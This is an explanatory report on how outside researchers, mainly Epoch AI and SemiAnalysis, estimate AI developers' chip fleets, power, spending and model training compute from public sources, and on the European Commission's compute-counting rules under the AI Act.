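# How outsiders estimate AI companies' compute, spending and staff from public sources

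## What is estimated, by whom and from which sources

The companies that develop the most capable AI models train and run them on large numbers of specialized processors (AI chips, or GPUs). Computing power, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to AI progress, but the companies seldom disclose how much they have, what they use it for, what it costs them or how many researchers work with it. Outsiders infer this information from public evidence. The two main estimators are Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, and SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm. Their published work on AI developers mostly covers a few American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

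### Quantities and units

News reports on AI compute switch freely between operations, chips, gigawatts and dollars. These measure different things, and converting one into another always requires an assumption.

Researchers measure the computation used to train a model as a total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. They can estimate it by multiplying the chip-time used by the chip's peak speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s), and by utilization, the share of that peak that the run achieves in useful work (often abbreviated MFU). Utilization is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for memory or for other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 "V100-days" of training, where one V100-day is a day of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations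 per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so with an assumed utilization of 30% the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve between 30% and 50%, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

A fleet's capacity is also a rate. Because fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, estimators convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 1,979 trillion such operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. These peak speeds come from data sheets, and chips can perform differently in use.

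Nobody can infer the size of a training run from the size of a company's chip fleet. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s. At 40% utilization, that whole fleet could repeat the Grok 4 run in a little over four days.

Electrical power is the quantity companies mention most often, and the most loosely defined. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, including chips, servers and network equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the facility's total power, which includes cooling, to its IT power. An H100 has a rated maximum of 700 watts. Its share of a standard server's power is 1,275 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,453 watts of IT power per chip once the remaining computing equipment is included. At a PUE of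 1.2, the facility needs about 1,740 watts per chip. A report of "100 megawatts" could therefore mean about 69,000 H100s if the figure is IT power, 57,000 if it covers the whole facility, or 143,000 if it is only the sum of the chips' ratings.

PUE can be measured as a yearly average or at peak load. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, but the peak value is higher because cooling needs are greatest on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the companies with very large cloud data centers, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence of another value.

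Even a well-defined power figure is a poor guide to growth in compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a database entry on one site in Nebraska, gives 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100 equivalents as of September 2026. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100 equivalents there, which is two thirds more power and about four and a half times as much compute.

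The same entry lists a capital cost of $9.0 billion. Epoch AI calculates this by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities, so it is not an independent check on the power estimate. Capital cost also differs from what an AI company spends in a year, since a developer that rents its chips pays for them by the hour or under long contracts. When spending is growing fast, analysts often quote a run rate, which is the spending of a short period scaled up to a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion, a run rate of close to $40 billion. Anthropic's actual spending over the preceding twelve months was much lower, because the bill had been rising throughout.

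The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google owns far more chips than are available to its laboratory Google DeepMind, because it rents some to outside customers, including Anthropic, and needs others for its own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who holds the chips, and a different database tracks who uses them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* gives a best guess of under 4 million H100e for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at the end of 2025, while Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by then. Some of those chips were not yet running, because the deployment lag between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center can last several months.

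### The two main estimators

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine learning models. After their 2022 paper on trends in training compute attracted readers, they set up an organization. It now maintains databases of more than 3,200 AI systems and of chip sales, chip owners, data centers and AI companies. Anyone may reuse the data with attribution. The code for many estimates is also public, so a reader who distrusts an assumption can change it and rerun the model.

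Epoch AI gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from this donor totaling about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026 and $2.7 million in March 2026 for the data center tracker. Other donations with a stated sum total a little over $2 million. Epoch AI also does commissioned work, and its clients and partners have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose compute it estimates, as well as investment firms and government bodies in Britain and the European Union. One of its criteria for choosing partners is editorial independence over publishable results. It also discloses that it keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

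Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis in 2020, and in September 2026 it bought the investment research firm Citrini Research, according to 董, in *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*, a news report that relays Bloomberg. SemiAnalysis is funded by its customers. It sells fourteen data models, on subjects from chip factories to the cost of renting GPUs, to cloud operators, semiconductor companies and investors. It also does consulting and publishes a newsletter with more than 318,000 subscribers. A newsletter subscription does not include the models. SemiAnalysis staff need approval for every personal trade and face restrictions on hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities, according to its *Compliance Polices*.

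SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI differ greatly in how easily a reader can check their numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 facilities and promises to split OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts between training and inference (running trained models) for each building. Epoch AI has nothing that detailed. But buyers of the SemiAnalysis model get a spreadsheet and calls with analysts, while the public sees only what the firm chooses to put in its newsletter. The two sources are also not fully independent, since Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures for some of its chip prices.

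### Kinds of evidence

Research papers allow the most direct estimates of training compute. If a developer publishes a model's size and the quantity of its training data, an outsider can calculate the number of operations without knowing anything about the chips. Estimates are much less accurate without those details. Epoch AI grades each estimate by the range it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. This range extends a factor of 3 in either direction when the developer reports the essentials, a factor of 10 when there is more ambiguity, and a factor of about 31 when the estimate rests almost entirely on plausible guesses about hardware and training time. OpenAI's GPT-4, whose hardware outsiders know only from secondhand reports, is in the last group.

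Companies volunteer some figures, but they choose the units. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million GPUs of its Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales counts this as 3 million GPUs, because each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon and Huang was counting the pieces.

Securities filings are more dependable, because companies answer to regulators for what they put in them, but they are about money. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from AI computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It does not consistently break this revenue down by chip, so an estimator has to split it among products and then divide each product's share by its price. Epoch AI puts the average 2024 price of an H100 or the similar H200 between $25,000 and $32,000. The same revenue implies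 28% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one. Filings can also point to a customer without naming it. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so it is very likely the company Nvidia meant, though the sentence gives no figure.

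Supply-chain data help analysts count AI chips before they are sold. Each chip needs processed silicon wafers, a scarce form of packaging that joins its parts, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components estimates the supply of all three, using the revenue of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to estimate the wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* estimates how many chips the orders for wafers, packaging and memory would allow, counts actual shipments, and reconciles the two figures. SemiAnalysis has made some of this work public in its newsletter, where an early article, *AI Capacity Constraints*, forecast that Nvidia would ship more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. Component orders limit how many chips can be made, but they don't show which laboratory will rent them.

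Building and air quality permits show what a company plans to build at a site. A data center with diesel backup generators normally needs an air permit, and the application lists their number and capacity, often with blueprints and the owner's name. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI data centers it is increasingly lower, and plans change after the application is filed. Satellite images show what has actually been built. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much heat a building can shed, and from that its IT power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources, including permits, cooling equipment and chip counts, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

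Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data center. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the type and number of chips and the power consumption are hard to extract from images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had contributed to Epoch AI's data center project, accepts this point but defends using images to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Limiting the method to those uses seems right. It is even harder to establish from images who uses a building, and Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's presence at the Omaha site as speculative.

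Leaks and press reports provide information that no other source does, but they need the most care. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had an incentive to make its competitor look small to these investors. According to press reports, Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations for the difference between the two ratios, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, but has no evidence that settles which is correct.

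### From a disclosure to an estimate

OpenAI, for example, has disclosed its power capacity at the end of each year, including 1.9 gigawatts for 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into an estimated number of chips.

1. It allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own accounting, with a slight lean upward.
2. It decides what kind of power OpenAI meant. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance to IT power and 10% to the whole facility, in which case it divides by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. The central result after both steps is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.
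3. It assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year resembled Nvidia's sales mix, shifted by a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters.
4. It divides the power among those chips according to the watts each type needs, and adds up their speeds in H100e.

Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. To get the interval, it runs the calculation many times, drawing different values for each uncertain input, and drops the lowest and highest 5% of the results. Epoch AI acknowledges that the input ranges are partly guesswork, which limits how reliable the interval is.

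The estimate depends heavily on the chip mix. If OpenAI had only H100s, 1,950 megawatts would amount to about 1.34 million H100e. If it had only GB200s, a Blackwell product that delivers 2.53 H100e for 2,090 watts, the total would be 2.36 million. The estimate also depends on how "gigawatts" is read. Epoch AI prefers to read it as IT power, partly because the alternative leads to a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million. This argument is weaker than it looks. Simple division gives a total that low only with a PUE near the top of the assumed range, and the argument relies on a prior belief about the number being estimated.

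A second method uses OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, and the going hourly price of a GPU instead of the power figure. Epoch AI uses it to estimate that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the first result. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, with estimates of 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

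## Estimating the compute used to train one model

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can be classed as posing "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. Few developers of leading models publish how much compute they used for training. Epoch AI uses the developer's own number where one exists. Otherwise it counts the operations that the model's design and data require, calculates from the number of chips and how long they ran, or works backward from the model's test scores. It prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about how much of the chips' capacity the training used.

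### Counting operations

A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the chips run a forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to improve that prediction.

In the forward pass, nearly every parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass takes about four, because it has two such calculations to do. One finds how the prediction error depends on the parameter itself. The other finds how the error depends on the incoming number, which the preceding layer needs for its own adjustments. Together, the two passes take six operations per parameter and token:

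compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a developer goes through the same data several times, the tokens count each time.

The European Commission (2025) applies this formula to several unnamed small models in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the results show that a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

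An estimator who knows a model's design in detail can add up the operations layer by layer instead of using the formula. Epoch AI does this for the original transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models still use. A forward pass takes about 310 million operations per token. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the total with the backward pass is 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the model's 213 million parameters, the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is more than a third too high. The estimate is too high because the formula includes about 62 million parameters in the embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. The chip looks these parameters up without doing arithmetic on them. In models with hundreds of billions of parameters, such tables are a very small share of the total.

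Many recent models need a different correction. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of each layer are divided into many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The formula should count only the parameters active for each token. According to the Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times as much and far above the European threshold.

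DeepSeek's engineers have published operation counts that can be used to check the shortcut. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the operations per training token for two DeepSeek models, one model from Alibaba's Qwen series and one from Meta's Llama series, all at a text length of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Shortcut (billions of operations per token) | Count by Zhao and colleagues |
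|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 | 126 | 155 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 222 | 250 |
| Qwen-72B | 72 | 432 | 394 |
| Llama 405B | 405 | 2,430 | 2,448 |

The shortcut is within 20% of the detailed count for all four models. It is too low for the two DeepSeek models, probably because it leaves out the part of the attention mechanism that compares each token with earlier ones. These comparisons involve no parameters, and the number of operations they take per token grows with the length of the text. For most purposes this error hardly matters, because outsiders' figures for parameters and tokens are usually much less certain.

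### Chips and time

When a developer says more about its hardware than about its model, an estimator can multiply four quantities:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

The ImageGPT estimate in the previous section, 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP from 2,500 V100-days, is of this kind. Epoch AI had to assume the number format as well as the utilization. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and the peak speed in that estimate applies only to 16-bit arithmetic on the V100's specialized matrix units. OpenAI did not state the format, but 16-bit was a reasonable guess for a large company in 2020.

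The number format can affect the estimate more than utilization does. Utilization is usually between 30% and 50%, so uncertainty about it changes the estimate by a factor of up to about 1.7. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 chip, but not which number format they used or whether they used the chip's matrix units. Epoch AI calculates that these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

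### Both methods applied to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek has published enough to estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute both ways. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the 2.664 million chip-hours used for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Their peak speeds are the same as the H100's, about 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit.

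The chip-hours amount to 9.59 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations from the shortcut by this number gives 343 trillion operations per second per chip, a utilization of 35% at the 16-bit peak and 17% at the 8-bit peak. The more exact count of 250 billion operations per token raises the total to 3.70 × 10²⁴ operations, the speed to 386 trillion operations per second per chip, and the utilization to 39% at the 16-bit peak and 19% at the 8-bit peak. Zhao and colleagues report a measured speed of 385 trillion and a utilization of 38.9%, which they calculate against the 16-bit peak.

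The figures agree closely, but they all come from DeepSeek, so their consistency cannot rule out an error or omission that affects them all. Training throughput also fits. At the 272.8 billion tokens a day that Zhao and colleagues give for 2,048 chips, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours. These figures cover one training run, not the research and experiments before it, so they do not settle the later dispute over how many chips DeepSeek has and what it spends.

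An outsider who had only the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 could overestimate its training compute by using the chip's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic in 8-bit format, but at the usual utilization of 30% to 50%, the 8-bit peak gives 5.7 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and even the low end is far above the actual total. The 16-bit peak gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the actual total. The usual utilization figures come mostly from 16-bit training, so combining them with an 8-bit peak counts a speedup that the developer did not fully achieve.

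Even a utilization figure measured by the developer is somewhat ambiguous. Each token in a language model attends only to earlier tokens, so about half of the table of comparisons between tokens is unnecessary. For the same run on the same chips, Zhao and colleagues get 38.9% if they count only the necessary half and 43.7% if they count the whole table.

### Working backward from benchmark scores

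For many commercial models, outsiders know neither the design nor the hardware. They do know how well the models perform on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models with more training compute tend to score higher, so Epoch AI reads the relationship in reverse:

1. It collects the benchmark scores of many models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off near the maximum.
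3. It finds the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score and reads off the compute.
4. It takes the median of the results from all available benchmarks.

The main difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get more performance from the same compute. An estimator who compares an efficient new model with older ones will overestimate its training compute. To reduce this error when estimating compute for the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

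Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models of known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against a true value of 3.8 × 10²⁵. It was much less accurate for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient mixture-of-experts model, giving 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴. The test covered models whose developers publish their compute, and the method may do worse for models whose developers don't, which are the ones it is needed for.

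Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, it estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10²⁶. Even the lower figure is almost twice the benchmark-based estimate. The hardware evidence probably deserves more weight, since Epoch AI itself considered it better than the evidence on FLOP. The benchmark-based estimate may be low because GPT-4.5 was larger than any model used to fit the curves, and near the top of an S-shaped curve a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

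Researchers who study how performance depends on compute have to leave these estimates out, because they were calculated from an assumed relationship between the two. Each estimate falls close to the curve used to produce it, so including it would make the relationship look tighter than it is. It would also hide progress in efficiency, because if a developer achieved a high score with unusually little compute, the database would record a large amount. Epoch AI labels each estimate with its method so that users can filter out this kind.

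### GPT-4

OpenAI has never published the size, training data or hardware of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The best-known account is SemiAnalysis's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", which they did not name. Only paying subscribers could read the details until someone posted them online. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* lists the main ones: about 1.8 trillion parameters, 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two experts active at a time, and about 13 trillion training tokens.

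The two active experts have 222 billion parameters together. With 13 trillion tokens, the shortcut gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That estimate is too low, because every token also passes through parameters outside the experts. If there were about 54 billion such parameters, the total would be 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

According to the leaked details, the training run used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilization. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the run would have taken between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the hardware method.

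This agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement for DeepSeek-V3, because both calculations draw on one anonymous account. Whoever compiled that account may have calculated the utilization from the operation count, which would guarantee a match. The estimate is plausible and nobody has published a better one, but no official figure supports it.

Some estimates for other companies' models also depend on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The startup Inflection said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute to train Inflection-2.5, which Epoch AI calculates to be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. But Epoch AI records 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, because Inflection had reported that much for an earlier, weaker model. An error in the GPT-4 estimate could therefore change which other models appear to cross the threshold.

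### How uncertain the estimates are

Epoch AI grades the entries in its database as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". As the previous section explained, these stand for 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 in each direction. The steps are equal on a logarithmic scale, at half an order of magnitude, one and one and a half. For an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the intervals are:

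| Grade | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 7 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁶ |

An entry can be rated "confident" even if the developer has not reported utilization, because the missing figure adds little uncertainty. The MedBERT entry is rated "likely" rather than "confident" because its number format is unknown.

Each grade applies to the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a good compute estimate can carry a poor grade because the parameter count or dataset size is uncertain. Epoch AI defines the grades as 90% intervals, but the database's main page describes them as if every record fell within its range. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the 90% definition dates from June 2024, and staff may have assigned some older grades by a looser standard.

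Grading these estimates takes considerable judgment, as GPT-4 shows. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, but Epoch AI labelled the same estimate "low-precision" in a list published in 2025. That is apparently the middle grade, and it seems to fit better. At the lower end of the speculative range, GPT-4 would have used only about a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's compute, which is hard to reconcile with what is known about OpenAI's resources and GPT-4's performance at the time.

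### Estimates for the newest models

That list contains 33 models that Epoch AI believed, in mid-2025, were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI rated nine of the estimates "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". The nine high-precision estimates are for models from companies that disclosed more, such as Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and none is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight of the ten speculative entries have no number, only a judgment that the model probably exceeds the threshold. The table shows some of the 33 models.

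| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Training time, chips, company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Parameters and tokens |
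| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Company remarks on its cost |
| o3 | OpenAI | None | Speculative | Likely base model, OpenAI's resources |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | None | Speculative | Likely base model, Google's resources |

The reasoning for Claude Opus 4 is typical of the lowest-grade estimates. Epoch AI starts from the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at roughly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assumes that Anthropic trained Opus 4 at a larger scale, perhaps comparable to that of GPT-4.5 or Grok-3.

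Public estimates are even scarcer for models released since then. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes only that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have carried out larger runs without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate them. The fleets described in the previous section could easily support a run of that size, so the lack of a larger known run is not by itself evidence of a slowdown.

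The same lack of disclosure makes forecasts hard to check. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80. Testing this projection requires compute estimates for the models whose compute has become hardest to estimate.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

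Besides becoming more secretive, developers have changed how they train models in ways that all three methods handle poorly. Post-training, which follows pre-training, shapes how a model answers and solves problems. It used to take so little compute that estimators could ignore it. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million training chip-hours, or 0.2%. But from about September 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the successful attempts.

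According to Epoch AI, this technique lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, although the factor is uncertain and varies by benchmark. An estimate of a reasoning model's compute based on its benchmark scores could therefore be wrong by a factor of 10, in addition to the method's ordinary errors, so Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models.

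Outsiders can still count operations in principle, but they need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many of those the developer used for training, and developers rarely publish these figures. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, at about two operations per active parameter per token. Training on that attempt takes another six. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the added training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute.

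The hardware method can overestimate the number of operations in reinforcement learning if the estimator assumes the 30% to 50% utilization typical of pre-training. Zhao and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning requires a great deal of generated text, and that a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Utilization may therefore be much lower in this phase.

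Synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model, also makes it unclear what counts as training compute. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. Including it can make the total many times larger. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, could generate a trillion tokens with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, but training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 50 times as much.

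### The European Commission's rules

The European Commission's guidelines for companies subject to the AI Act describe the same two calculations that Epoch AI prefers, one based on hardware and the other on operations. Under the guidelines, as in Epoch AI's estimates, every operation counts equally, whatever its number format. A company may use any method if, in its best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions.

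The general rule in the European Commission's guidelines is that all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities counts. For synthetic data that is not public, this includes the forward passes that generated it, even for material the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, to use the Commission's example, the compute for generating all 100 counts. If the same model generates the samples and learns from them, and the samples are equally long, generating each sample takes 2 units of compute and training on it takes 6. Generation then takes 200 units in total and training takes 60. An outsider who knew only the amount of data used for training would miss more than three quarters of the total. The general rule also seems to cover the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, though the guidelines do not mention them by name.

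Several kinds of compute need not be included:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- tests of the model that do not improve it, such as evaluations and searches for dangerous behavior;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, even if people learned from them how to train the model better;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from;
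- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning;
- the recalculation of intermediate results that the chips discarded to save memory.

Excluding parent models resolves Epoch AI's question about synthetic data, at least for legal purposes. A developer must count the compute a large model used to generate the data, but not the compute used to train that large model. This makes the calculation manageable, but a small model's total can omit compute that contributed much of its ability. Excluding recalculated results affects the hardware method. A chip is busy when it repeats earlier work, but that work doesn't count, so a company must use the share of peak speed that goes into useful model operations. The guidelines call this share only "GPU utilisation", which some engineers might take to mean the share of time that a chip is busy.

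The European Commission's guidance also appears to contain a mistake in how it limits the 6 × parameters × tokens formula to large models. It defines a model as large if its parameters number well over a twelfth of the tokens in its input, a condition that practically every language model meets. A model with a billion parameters would fail it only with an input of 12 billion tokens or more. The guidelines cite a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, but that paper compares the input length with the width of the model's layers, which is in the thousands. That comparison makes sense because it identifies the models for which attention adds little to the compute.

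The permitted error of 30% is far smaller than the factor of 3 allowed in Epoch AI's best grade. A developer can meet the standard without much difficulty because it has records of its chips and tokens, but outsiders generally cannot. This matters most for models near the threshold. Six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a small correction could move them below the threshold. Another 22 models were probably below it, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule out that they had crossed it.

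The European Commission and Epoch AI also group models differently. The Commission adds later fine-tuning to a model's cumulative total. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately, but its projection of future models counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, as one model. Neither total includes the experiments that precede a final training run, and the compute used for these can grow while the final run shrinks. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

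## Estimating how many AI chips exist and who owns them

Large training runs require thousands of AI chips, and most of the companies that sell these chips report their revenue every quarter. Outsiders therefore know more about the world's supply of chips than about how any one developer uses its share. They estimate the number of chips either by dividing a chipmaker's revenue by the prices of its chips or by working out how many chips could be made from the available components. Both methods give a world total, but dividing that total among owners requires further evidence.

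### From revenue to chips

To split Nvidia's revenue among its chips, Epoch AI relies mostly on executives' remarks on earnings calls. In simplified form, the calculation for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 runs as follows:

1. Epoch AI assumes that hardware brought in 95% to 99% of Nvidia's $102.3 billion of computing revenue, and software and cloud services the rest. At 97%, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion.
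2. About 13% of this, or $12.9 billion, came from the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. At $12,200 each, that makes 1.06 million H20s.
3. Another $11 billion came from the first Blackwell chips.
4. The remaining $75.3 billion came mainly from the H100 and the similar H200, which Epoch AI groups together as Hoppers. At $28,200 each, Nvidia sold 2.67 million of them.

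Epoch AI's full model gives about 2.7 million Hoppers for 2024. With Epoch AI's price range of $25,000 to $32,000, the count could be from 2.4 to 3.0 million. Analysts quoted by Reuters put H20 shipments that year at about 1 million.

The price range is wide partly because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s sold for about 38% more than the chips alone. If Nvidia had sold all its chips in servers, dividing its revenue by the price of a single chip would greatly overestimate the number of chips. A 2023 article put Nvidia's own servers at only about 20% of its data center revenue, so Epoch AI uses wider price ranges instead of making a separate correction.

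Nvidia's own count provides a check on Epoch AI's model. According to Jensen Huang, the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is only 2% below Huang's, but it has too many Hoppers and too few of the faster Blackwells. If each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100s, the model's total computing power is about 7% too low.

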